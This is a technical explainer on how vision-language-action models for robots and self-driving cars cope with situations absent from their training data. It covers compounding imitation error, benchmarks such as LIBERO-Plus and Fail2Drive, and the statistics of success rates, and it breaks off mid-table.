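# Out-of-distribution generalisation in driving and robot control: what reasoning, multimodal input and long context contribute

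## What it means for a situation to be new to a driving or robot model

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning system's ability to work well in situations that differ from its training data. Self-driving cars and general-purpose robots depend on it heavily. Both increasingly run on large neural networks that learn from recordings of people driving cars or operating robots, and no set of recordings covers everything that a street or a kitchen can contain. Developers hope to handle situations missing from the recordings by building models that accept text as well as images, write out some reasoning before they act, and use past observations.

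In 2026, Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, recalled thousands of cars after some of them drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement of a robot model, describes a robot whose developers asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had recorded no demonstrations. Closed ramps are common, and Waymo's recordings very probably contain some. Air fryers are common too, but hardly any robot has handled one. Both situations would ordinarily be called new, but more recordings of the same sort might solve only one of the two problems.

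### Imitation and the training distribution

Cars and robots of this kind are controlled by a policy, a learned function that takes in observations and outputs the next action. Developers usually start with imitation learning, in which they record people doing the task and adjust the network until it reproduces the recorded actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the most widely used form, behaviour cloning, as ordinary supervised prediction, where the network learns to predict the human's action from the observations at each recorded moment.

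The training distribution is the whole population of situations those recordings were drawn from, together with how often each kind occurs. A situation is in distribution if it resembles that population, and out of distribution (OOD) if it differs in a way that is relevant to the task. Irrelevant differences, such as an unusual bumper sticker on the car ahead, shouldn't count, because no two camera frames are identical. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. Some shifts that look trivial to a person can still cause a network to make mistakes, for instance when its output depends on a cue that accompanied the human's action but didn't cause it. Researchers call this fault causal confusion.

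### The shift a policy makes for itself

A driving policy can end up out of distribution through its own errors, even when the car meets nothing unusual. Human drivers keep close to the middle of the lane, so the training recordings contain few frames from half a metre to the left. If a small steering error takes the car there, the next prediction rests on little data and is probably worse, and the car drifts further. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph.

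Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (failure). Let ε be the rate at which the policy departs from the demonstrator's action, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visited. Write J for the expected total cost of a run. Then, in the form in which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result,

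J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + εT².

If mistakes did not affect later steps, the extra loss over a task of T steps would be at most εT, rather than εT². With an error rate of one in a thousand (ε = 0.001) and a task of 100 steps, εT is 0.1 and εT² is 10, so a policy with an excellent score on recorded data may lose the equivalent of ten whole steps per run. At 200 steps, εT is 0.2 and εT² is 40.

The worst case shows where the extra factor of T, the number of steps, comes from. Suppose a policy errs at the first step in 10% of 100-step runs and makes no other errors on the demonstrator's path. Its error rate on that path is one per thousand steps. But each bad start leads to situations the demonstrator never encountered, and if the policy then fails at all 100 steps, it averages 10 failures per run. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the average is about 5, because later errors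 leave fewer steps in which to fail. A run can't contain more than T failures, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the bound as the smaller of T and εT², where ε is the error rate on the demonstrator's path. At an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the two are equal, so the bound allows the policy to fail at every step.

How much this affects a real machine depends on whether it can recover from a mistake. In Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm, the half-trained policy acts, an expert labels the states it reached with the right actions, and the developers add those labels to the data and train again. If the policy has error rate ε on the states it reaches itself, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The value of u is small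 on a wide empty road but may be close to T on a cliff road.

Later theory has moved the estimate in both directions. Foster and colleagues proved that the error of behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss grows only linearly with T, the length of the task, provided that the demonstrator is deterministic and one policy serves every time step. This result doesn't carry over neatly to steering angles and joint positions, because a learner can match them only approximately, whereas it can match a chess move exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that smooth, deterministic imitators can then make errors that grow exponentially with T, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves.

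Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices in robotics counter the explosion. One is to commit to a short sequence of actions, a "chunk", instead of deciding afresh at every step, which works where the system is stable without feedback from the policy. The other, for systems that aren't, is to add noise while the expert demonstrates, so that the data also covers states near the expert's path. The figure of 10 is therefore a worst case under one set of assumptions, not a forecast for a particular robot. Because that worst case is possible, a tiny error on recorded data is weak evidence of good behaviour on the road.

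### Visual, semantic and behavioural shifts

Other shifts come from the world outside the policy. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort them by the part of the policy's input or output that they affect. They start from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and change one thing about it. The change is visual if the opening camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would now act differently. The definitions are for robot arms but extend to cars:

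| Shift | What changes | Robot example | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | The opening camera images | A table top of another colour | Low sun at a familiar junction |
| Semantic | The instruction | "Put the orange object on the plate" | "Turn left after the church" for "turn left at the next intersection" |
| Behavioural | The action an expert would take | A carrot that looks the same but weighs far more | Invisible ice on the road |

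A single change can be of more than one kind. Moving the carrot is both a visual and a behavioural change, and replacing it with a zucchini changes the image, the wording of the instruction and the grip. Gao and colleagues count seven combinations, which they divide into 22 axes, from camera viewpoint to surface friction.

When a shift has no behavioural part, the expert's action stays the same, so a policy whose output doesn't change will succeed. That policy will fail if the shift changes the expert's action.

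Road signs fit these definitions awkwardly. A closed ramp counts as visual and behavioural, because the policy receives the closure sign as pixels while the passenger's instruction stays the same. But the difficulty lies in interpreting the sign, since a policy could detect it perfectly and still take the ramp.

### Rare, absent, or newly combined

People in the industry use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. The term blurs two different problems. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), an account of the launch of NVIDIA's driving models, first uses it for rare, complex scenarios and soon afterwards discusses situations outside a model's training experience.

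If a situation appears once in 100,000 driving clips, a company with ten million clips has about a hundred examples of it. A policy could get all hundred wrong and its average training error would rise by only one part in 100,000, so training does little to correct it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper behind the first of NVIDIA's models, refers to this sort of case when it calls imitation-trained driving brittle in scenarios "where supervision is sparse". Developers can collect more examples or give the existing ones more weight, but neither helps with a situation that is absent from the data, where the right action has to come from some other source.

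A situation can be partly new because it combines familiar parts in a new way. A robot's training data may include thousands of recordings of drawers opening and thousands of hands lifting vegetables, but none of a vegetable being put into a drawer-shaped basket. Solving such a task by recombining skills learned elsewhere is called compositional generalisation. Language models do this routinely. For example, a model that can translate into French and write structured data files will produce French in a structured file when asked. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, the technical paper on Physical Intelligence's model, call this ability arguably the cornerstone of generalist ability and say that robotics has so far not achieved it. It is appealing partly because there are far fewer parts to record than combinations. Fifty road layouts, twenty kinds of weather and a hundred kinds of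 obstacle are 170 things to record, but they make 100,000 combinations.

### Why novelty is hard to prove

Telling whether a situation is absent from the training data or just rare requires searching the data, which is hard with current datasets even for the people who own them. After "a lot of searching" for the air fryer, Physical Intelligence staff found two of their own recordings in which a robot closes one, plus some material in DROID, an open-source robot dataset. They suspect that general image and text data from the web also contributed. The task was therefore not quite as new as it had seemed, though the recordings look very different from what the robot did in the test.

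Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset holds so many scenes that it may well include a related skill, either under another label or as an incidental part of another task. They reply that remixing old skills is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that a user who wants the sweet potato cooked won't care. That's a fair answer for the user, but it is less useful for predicting how the model will handle another appliance, because a success that relies on a near-duplicate in the data is weak evidence about an appliance without one.

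Outsiders have a harder time checking whether a model has trained on a situation. NVIDIA has been unusually generous in publishing 1,727 hours of driving data from 25 countries, but this is only a subset of the data behind Alpamayo 1. A researcher who finds no closed ramps in it therefore can't conclude that the model never trained on one. If a company keeps its recordings private, outsiders can't search them at all.

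Researchers have two partial solutions to this problem. Gao and colleagues measure novelty against a chosen base task instead of the whole dataset, which makes a test reproducible but doesn't account for what else the model has trained on. A team can also test a pairing, such as a robot and a task, that it knows it never recorded. Ai and colleagues had a pair of heavy industrial arms fold shirts after collecting all their laundry data on other robots.

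### From camera images to motion

The models discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Each begins as a vision-language model (VLM), a network that learns from images and text, much of it from the web, and answers in text. Developers then add an action decoder (also called an action head or action expert), which produces motor commands or a path to drive, and train the combined model on robot or driving data.

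In each cycle, π0.7 receives images from up to four cameras, each with up to six frames of history taken a second apart. A vision encoder converts the images into tokens, the numerical units that a language model processes, and compresses the history into as many tokens as a single frame would take. A VLM with four billion parameters processes these tokens along with the robot's joint positions and a text prompt, such as "peel vegetables". The action expert, a smaller network of 860 million parameters, then uses the VLM's internal activations to refine random noise into 50 consecutive motor commands in five passes. On most of the company's robots, 50 commands produce one second of motion. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the policy then plans again from newer images.

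*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo adds a stage. The inputs are images from several cameras, the car's own recent motion and a text prompt. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the prompt instructs the model to output its reasoning before the future trajectory. The VLM then writes, one token at a time, a "chain of causation", a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. The action expert can use everything the VLM has computed so far for both the images and the written text. It turns noise into a series of acceleration and curvature values, and a simple conversion turns those into a path.

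Not every driving VLA works this way. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also describes models that write out their actions as text, models that calculate steering and throttle values directly, and models that score candidate paths and pick the best. In some designs, the VLM only advises a separate, faster planner.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before acting. Some models do extra computation before acting without putting it into words, which researchers call latent reasoning. Context is everything the model receives at the moment of acting, including current observations, history, instructions and examples. π0.7's context can include a requested quality score and a computer-generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A model's weights are fixed after training, but its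 context changes from second to second, so a fact about one kitchen on one morning can reach the model only through its context.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, researchers compare the model's planned movement with a recording of what a human did, without carrying out the plan. In a closed-loop test, the model acts in a simulator or the real world, so its errors affect what the cameras capture next. Robot researchers mostly use closed-loop tests and report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. Driving researchers often use open-loop scores, which take few resources and put nobody at risk.

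Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give quite different impressions of the same model. NVIDIA ran both on Alpamayo 2 Super, a later and larger member of the family. In the open-loop test, the model proposed six paths for each of 1,434 difficult samples, and the closest of the six lay on average 0.911 metres from the recorded path over the following 6.4 seconds. Best-of-six is a lenient score, because a car can only drive one path. Closed-loop simulation of 913 reconstructed scenes revealed collisions and close encounters that the open-loop figures had missed. The compounding-error bound gives a reason to expect this, since an open-loop test measures something like ε, the error on the demonstrator's states, while a closed-loop test measures something like J.

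Control engineers also use "open loop" in another sense. Zhang and colleagues call it open-loop control when a robot executes a chunk of actions without using new camera images. Such a robot can still undergo a closed-loop test.

### The argument for reasoning, multimodal input and long context

Developers rarely explain in full why reasoning, multimodal input and long context should help with new situations. The strongest version of the argument has five premises, and the example of a closed freeway ramp will illustrate them.

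1. *Pretraining holds knowledge that driving and robot data lack.* Driving logs record what drivers did and almost never why. Text and images from the web explain closure signs, detours and air-fryer baskets many times over, and a VLA inherits this material through its VLM. Physical Intelligence already credits web data with part of what its robot could do with the air fryer.

2. *Reasoning can apply that knowledge to a new case.* Hu and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of purely visual driving models to their lack of any such step, which leaves them poorly equipped for ambiguous scenes. Suppose a model writes that the sign closes the ramp, so the car should stay on the freeway and leave at the next exit. It has then converted a situation absent from its driving data into a sequence of manoeuvres that are all common there.

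3. *The actions follow the reasoning.* Staying in lane is about the most frequent manoeuvre in any driving dataset, so once the text has settled on it, the action decoder has an easy job. Developers can also train for the link directly. The team behind *Alpamayo-R1* matched reasoning traces to recorded driving behaviour, and then used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to enforce consistency between text and trajectory. The degree of match between stated and executed actions is reasoning-action coherence.

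4. *Longer context supplies missing facts.* No amount of pretraining can reveal that this ramp closed this morning. The sign may have left the cameras' view before the car reaches the barrier, and a policy that works from a single frame has then lost it. A history of observations preserves it. An instruction, an example or a picture of the goal can supply facts that the cameras never captured.

5. *The benefits add up.* The ingredients make good different deficits, so a model with all of them should gain more than a model with any one. General knowledge is worth little to a car without a way to apply it to the road ahead, and reasoning easily goes wrong when the facts of the moment are missing. Physical Intelligence expects future models to "think through" possible ways of doing an unfamiliar task, act on them, and revise the plan in the light of the outcome.

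The argument holds if the added ingredients make a model fail less often in situations that nobody recorded, even if it still gets some strange cases wrong. The practical gain would then be large. Developers could record the 170 parts and leave most of the 100,000 combinations to the model. Ai and colleagues hope that a robot's owner could prompt the robot to do a new job instead of waiting for somebody to collect the data.

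## How multi-task robot policies fail when conditions change

The most widely used test of robot policies is LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does household chores such as putting a bowl on a stove. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and carries knowledge from the old ones to the new. VLA developers now simply train a policy on demonstrations of 40 tasks and count how often it completes the same tasks in the simulator. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes the four suites of tasks: Spatial varies where objects are, Object varies the objects themselves, Goal varies what the robot must do with them, and Long combines all three variations in tasks with several stages. Several recent models have average success rates above 98%.

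The policy has trained on every task in the LIBERO suites, so the variation between tasks doesn't test generalisation to new ones. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the training and test versions of a single task. The instruction, scenery, objects and goal are identical, and the objects' starting positions differ too little to notice in the images. *APT* (2026), a paper on pretraining the action expert, classes LIBERO as an in-distribution test. A policy could do well by memorising roughly one movement per task, so even a score of 98% doesn't rule out memorisation.

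### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered LIBERO's test scenes in seven ways, one at a time, and tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on them. One was OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, trained on about 970,000 robot recordings. Three were versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate successor that outputs several actions at once. The others were π0 and π0-FAST, which are forerunners of π0.7, and Nora, WorldVLA, UniVLA and RIPT-VLA. In the unaltered scenes, the models' success rates ranged from 77% to 98%, averaging 91%. The table shows averages over the ten models, with falls in success rate given in percentage points.

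| Change | What the researchers altered | Average success afterwards | Average fall | Smallest and largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | Distance, position and angle of the main camera | 28% | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Robot starting pose | The arm's joint angles at the start | 31% | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Sensor noise | Blur, fog and similar distortions of the image | 51% | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a target object in another place | 61% | 30 | 15 to 61 |
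| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 61% | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Wording | A longer or more roundabout instruction | 65% | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table top | 68% | 23 | 3 to 65 |

Much of the variation between models comes from hardware. OpenVLA-OFT normally receives images from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the gripper and so keeps the object in view when the main camera moves. Changing the main camera's view cut its success rate from 97% to 60%, while the version without the wrist camera fell from 95% to 17%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models that still had their wrist cameras succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. A policy can therefore appear robust to lighting changes because they barely affect the images from one of its cameras.

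According to the supplement to *LIBERO-Plus*, the main camera could swing up to 75 degrees around the scene or move to twice its original distance. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, which is debatable for the camera. To build a public benchmark from the altered scenes, the team started with 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of its baseline models had solved, which left 10,030. Scores on the benchmark are therefore lower than they would be on a random sample of such changes.

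Further training on over 20,000 newly generated demonstrations with altered scenes raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall score from 68% to about 80%. Its score with a changed camera view rose from 56% to 93%, but its score with a changed starting pose rose only from 22% to 30%. The new demonstrations covered every kind of change except starting pose. Most of the improvement seems to have come from adding particular conditions to the training data, and little of it carried over to the one left out.

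Changes also do more harm together than their separate effects predict. Suppose a new camera view leaves a policy with 60% of its usual successes and blur leaves it with 80%. If the two effects were independent, both at once would leave 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under single changes and pairs of changes, made essentially this comparison, and found that success under pairs was consistently lower than the product. This suggests that developers who record training data for each change separately can't count on a model of this generation to handle the combinations.

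### Ignoring what matters, breaking on what doesn't

Rewording the instruction reduced the models' performance relatively little. To test whether this reflected good language understanding, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on the Object suite but dropped substantially on the Long suite. The researchers then kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", for example. Success rates fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still picked up the soup.

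This behaviour is unsurprising given the training data. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of only 2.6 tasks per scene in LIBERO. If a certain arrangement of cans and basket always comes with the request for soup, the image alone determines the right action, so training does not penalise the network for ignoring the text, which is a form of causal confusion.

Zhou and colleagues found the same with objects. When they asked for a bottle of salad dressing but removed it from the scene, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with a string of random letters produced nearly the same movement. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely when the researchers moved the object more than 0.2 simulator units, because the arm kept reaching for the old position. π0.5, a later model from Physical Intelligence, did not fail completely until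 about 0.4 units.

In all these cases the policy ignores a change that matters. Policies can also fail when a change is irrelevant to the task. WorldVLA's success rate fell from 79% to 15% when the background changed, even though a brick texture on the wall behind the table, for example, doesn't affect how to pick up a bowl. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, the paper behind the LIBERO-Gen benchmark, describes high-scoring models that have both faults.

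The distinction affects how to read a robustness score. A policy that ignores its instructions will appear fully robust to paraphrases, and one that replays a memorised movement will appear robust to new wallpaper. A test of irrelevant changes is therefore informative only alongside a test of relevant ones. A policy that still fetches the soup after a paraphrase, and fetches the tomato sauce when asked for it, has shown that it uses the words. As *APT* points out, LIBERO-Plus leaves the meaning of the task unchanged in all seven of its categories, so its main scores cover only irrelevant changes. The tests with deleted and swapped instructions were additional experiments.

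### Recombination, cumulative changes and safety

LIBERO-Gen separates compositional tests, which recombine familiar elements, from tests in which the domain itself is new. π0.5, the best of the models tested, succeeded in 64.0% of the compositional trials that varied spatial arrangement, but in only 21.2% of those that varied the task. In a smaller example from Zhou and colleagues, a policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told in a single instruction to do one and then the other.

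LIBERO-X grades the difficulty instead. Wang and colleagues recorded 2,520 new demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, with about six tasks per scene, so that a policy can't infer the task from the picture. They trained five models on these data and tested them on five levels, each of which keeps the changes of the level below and adds another:

| Level | What it adds | Average of five models | π0.5 |
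|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in object position | 39% | 65% |
| 2 | Larger shifts in position | 30% | 53% |
| 3 | Rearranged scenes, such as a target and another object swapped | 17% | 36% |
| 4 | New colours, textures and sizes, unseen objects, lookalikes | 11% | 24% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8% | 18% |

The largest drop, of almost 13 points, came from rearranging the scene. Within level 4, π0.5 succeeded in 29% of trials with lookalike objects nearby but in only 7% of those with an unseen object. Its VLM may well have recognised the unseen object without that knowledge reaching the controls. Scores were low even at level 1, where the scenes closely resemble the training data, so changed conditions may not explain all the failures. The models had only about four demonstrations per task, which accounts for part of the difficulty, and Wang and colleagues also stopped each trial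 at 1.1 times the average human completion time.

Wang and colleagues also tested an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on the 20,000 demonstrations of LIBERO-Plus. On LIBERO-X, it scored 0.9% at level 1 and zero at level 5. They attribute this to the narrow range of movements in those demonstrations, which replay LIBERO's original trajectories in altered scenery. The other models had trained on LIBERO-X's own tasks and this one had not, so the scores are not directly comparable. The result does show that robustness gained on one benchmark may not transfer at all to a similar one, even in the same simulator.

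The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes VLA-Arena as a benchmark of 170 tasks in four groups: safety, distracting objects, extrapolation and long sequences. Policies train only on the easiest of three difficulty levels. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in about 69% of trials at that level, 38% at the next and 26% at the hardest. On long sequences, every model tested had a success rate close to zero at the two harder levels, including the StellaVLA model, which receives a demonstration of the target task at test time.

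The survey also lists insufficient regard for safety constraints among VLA-Arena's main findings. An ordinary success rate doesn't measure this, because a robot that knocks over a glass while putting a carrot on a plate still counts as successful. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which presents a benchmark with 13 hazard categories, reports that weaker models failed more dangerously, not more conservatively. Changes to the scene and the camera images reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording of the instructions did.

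### Whether real robots fail the same way

LIBERO's graphics are crude, and its arm doesn't move quite like a real one, so a policy might fail there for reasons that wouldn't arise in a real kitchen. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) built a more faithful simulator. They adjusted the simulated joints until replayed movements matched those of a physical arm, then ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, covering three models, seven tasks and five kinds of change. They scored each trial by how far the robot got, with equal credit for stages such as reaching, grasping and lifting. Real and simulated scores correlated strongly, overall and under each kind of change. The trials tested visual and behavioural changes but no changes to the instruction.

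They then ran about 4,000 trials per model in the simulator, with 15 kinds of change. The changes with the largest effect were an unseen object to handle, a different object position, and distracting objects in the scene, followed by instructions that called for general knowledge. Blur and lighting had the least effect.

REALM ranks the changes differently from LIBERO-Plus. Moving the camera was the most harmful of seven changes in LIBERO-Plus, but only the eighth most harmful of fifteen in REALM, where it sometimes improved scores. The ranks aren't strictly comparable because the two papers used different measures and different sizes of change. But the policies in REALM had trained on DROID, a dataset with an unusually wide range of camera positions, whereas LIBERO's demonstrations show each scene from a single position. Such rankings may therefore reflect the training data as much as VLAs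 in general.

Gao and colleagues tested OpenVLA, the smaller MiniVLA and a reimplementation of π0 on physical robots. They trained each model on Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations, and added 10 or 50 demonstrations of each of four base tasks in a toy sink. They then made 55 changes to those tasks and ran each base task and each changed version five times per model, 885 trials in all. The models did poorly on most kinds of change. They did better under visual changes than behavioural ones, except when the camera moved. They also did poorly on most changes to the instruction, even though every model contained a language model trained on large amounts of text.

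The team also varied the training data and the size of the language model. Training OpenVLA on a much larger collection of robot data raised its success rate from 22% to 48% when changes were both visual and behavioural. With a language model of seven billion parameters instead of half a billion, success on reworded or indirect instructions was 35% rather than 18%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding questions about images to the training data raised success under visual changes from 30% to 45% but hardly helped with instructions.

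These were small open models, and Gao and colleagues' second study suggests that much more data and a stronger VLM help a lot. The study used a two-armed robot to test Gemini Robotics On-Device, a proprietary Google DeepMind model trained on thousands of hours of demonstrations. The model consistently did better than a π0 reimplementation and an ordinary multi-task policy. When the instruction was translated into another language, it kept working while the others failed almost entirely.

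*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) compares three generalist policies with a specialist on a two-armed robot. The specialist, ACT, is a small network without language input that learns one task from scratch in about two hours. The generalists, π0, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, were all pretrained on large robot datasets. The tasks were wiping a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. Each task had 100 demonstrations, except folding shorts, which had 200.

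| Average over four tasks | Familiar objects and places | Familiar objects, new places | Unseen objects, new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72% | 67% | 59% |
| ACT | 48% | 18% | 6% |
| RDT-1B | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13% | 7% | 6% |

Under familiar conditions, ACT scored 86% at wiping dishes and π0 scored 87%. When the objects moved, ACT fell to 36% and π0 to 85%. With unseen objects, ACT scored 12% and π0 81%. Pretraining alone doesn't seem to explain π0's advantage, because the two other pretrained models did poorly in all conditions, often bringing the gripper to within a centimetre of the sponge and then missing it. However, those two models were trained on all the tasks together, while π0 and ACT had a separate copy for each task, so the experiment can't isolate what made π0 adaptable.

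π0's steadiness here is hard to square with its collapse in LIBERO-PRO, where moving an object by a small amount was enough to defeat it. The likeliest explanation is again the data. Zhang and colleagues deliberately recorded demonstrations with a range of starting positions, so π0 had practised adjusting its reach. ACT learned from the same kind of demonstrations and adjusted much less, so the data can't be the whole story.

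### Testing inside a generated video

Physical trials are slow, and some are too dangerous to run. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) tested policies in a closed loop with a video generator instead of a robot or a conventional physics simulator. The team trained Google's Veo 2 model further on robot recordings to generate what four cameras would see next, given a starting image and a series of planned arm positions. The policy receives these frames in place of real camera images and chooses its next movements, which the generator then uses to produce more frames.

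To create a new situation, the team uses an image editor to add something to the opening frame, such as a red cloth or a stuffed toy. A second version of Veo then fills in the views from the other cameras. The team compared the videos' predictions with the results of more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The predictions ranked the versions well. For the strongest policy, they also ranked four changes correctly by difficulty. Extra toys did the least harm, a new background did more, and an unseen object to handle did the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these conditions was 0.86, which is encouraging but based on only a handful of points.

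The videos also showed one cause of failure. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, the more familiar object. The team could also simulate hazards. When asked to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when asked to close a laptop, it shut the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. The physical robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when tested with real props.

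The method predicted lower success rates than the real ones, so for now it can be used to rank policies but not to estimate how often one will succeed. Episodes last eight seconds, and people still have to score them. Simulated contact with small objects is unreliable, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere. A more basic difficulty is that a situation unfamiliar to the policy may also be unfamiliar to the learned simulator. If Veo's training data included few examples of brushes slipping out of a gripper, its videos may be wrong in just those trials where the policy's behaviour is hardest to predict.

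### How much a success rate can prove

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers published between 2023 and May 2026, sets four conditions for a benchmark score to support a claim of progress. The benchmark must separate the best models from one another, the metric must capture the ability in question, the procedure must be standard enough to allow comparison between papers, and there must be good grounds for inferring real performance from the score. The survey concludes that current practice fails on all four.

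LIBERO barely separates the leading models, which score within about two points of each other near the maximum score. On RoboCasa, a simulator with richer scenes, strong recent models score about 40% to 55%, which leaves room to tell them apart. 58% of the papers report only the success rate, so they leave out speed, rough handling and recovery from mistakes. On real robots, most teams design their own tasks, objects and rules for success.

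REALM is intended to meet the fourth condition, but according to the survey, such a check does not stay valid indefinitely. SimplerEnv, an earlier simulator, predicted real performance well for the robots it was built around but later failed to do so for newer generalist policies.

Only 16.7% of the papers report a confidence interval or anything similar. Suppose a robot succeeds in 30 of 50 trials. Its observed success rate is 60%, but a somewhat better or worse policy could easily have produced the same count. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

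(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For a policy that succeeds in 60% of 50 trials (p = 0.6, n = 50), this gives 0.593 ± 0.131, or about 46% to 72%. A rival policy that succeeds in 36 of 50 trials (72%) leads by 12 points, but that lead could easily be due to chance. With 50 independent trials each and similar success rates, a lead has to reach about 18 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

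Fifty trials is a lot for this field. Many real-robot studies run 10 to 20 per task, according to the survey. Six successes in ten trials is also 60%, but with an interval of about 31% to 83%. Many published claims that one policy beats another on a particular task, or that a policy lost only a few points under new conditions, are therefore weakly supported. The problem persists even in simulation, where trials are easier to run. A full run of LIBERO has 2,000 trials, 50 for each of 40 tasks, and a difference between 98.5% and 98.0% could still be due to chance.

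Teams can learn more from the same number of trials by pooling conditions, or by starting every policy from the same positions so that none gets easier starts. Gao and colleagues pooled their five-trial conditions into broader groups before comparing models. However, three of their comparisons of ingredients had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and with five such tests there is about a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if no real differences exist. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) uses the same 50 starting states for each method in a LIBERO-based test of recombination, which changes only one of the target object, the destination or the scene at a time.

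Zhang and colleagues reused starting positions and calculated Wilson intervals. Some of their percentages are puzzling, because success rates over 50 trials can only be even numbers and they report 87% and 85%. If the reported figures are right, ACT's fall from 86% to 36% when the dishes moved is far too large to be chance. π0's fall from 87% to 81% with unseen dishes could be chance, since an observed 81% in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 90%.

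## How driving systems fail in rare situations

CARLA, the simulator that driving researchers most often use for closed-loop tests, has much the same weakness as LIBERO, because models usually train on the kinds of scene used in the test. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much a change of scene affects scores, using 100 pairs of simulated routes that average 219 metres in length. Both routes in a pair follow the same stretch of road in the same traffic, but one has an ordinary CARLA scene or an open road, and the other has a scene that CARLA doesn't normally contain. Each model drove every route three times. Apart from chance, any difference in a model's results between the two routes must come from the new scene.

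The new scenes belong to 17 classes in four categories. The last column shows the average drop in score for the four strongest models.

| Category | Example of a new scene | Right response | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A construction site beside the car's lane | Drive on as normal | 4% |
| Visual, slowing | A deer crosses instead of a pedestrian | Brake | 7% |
| Visual, steering | An unfamiliar object blocks the lane | Steer around it | 34% |
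| Behavioural | Trucks or hay bales block the whole road | Stop and wait | 54% |

The score combines two measures. The driving score (DS) is the share of the route that the car completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. The success rate (SR) counts only the routes that the car finished without such an offence. Gerstenecker and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two,

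HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR),

which lies closer to the lower value than an ordinary average does, so a model gains little from a high driving score if it rarely completes a route cleanly. Falls are relative to the starting value. SimLingo's success rate dropped from 79% to 55%, for example, which counts as a fall of 31%, not 24%.

| Model | What it receives | Success, familiar | Success, new | HM, familiar | HM, new | Fall in HM |
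|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39% | 31% | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36% | 28% | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion (language model) | Six cameras | 52% | 46% | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 71% | 57% | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
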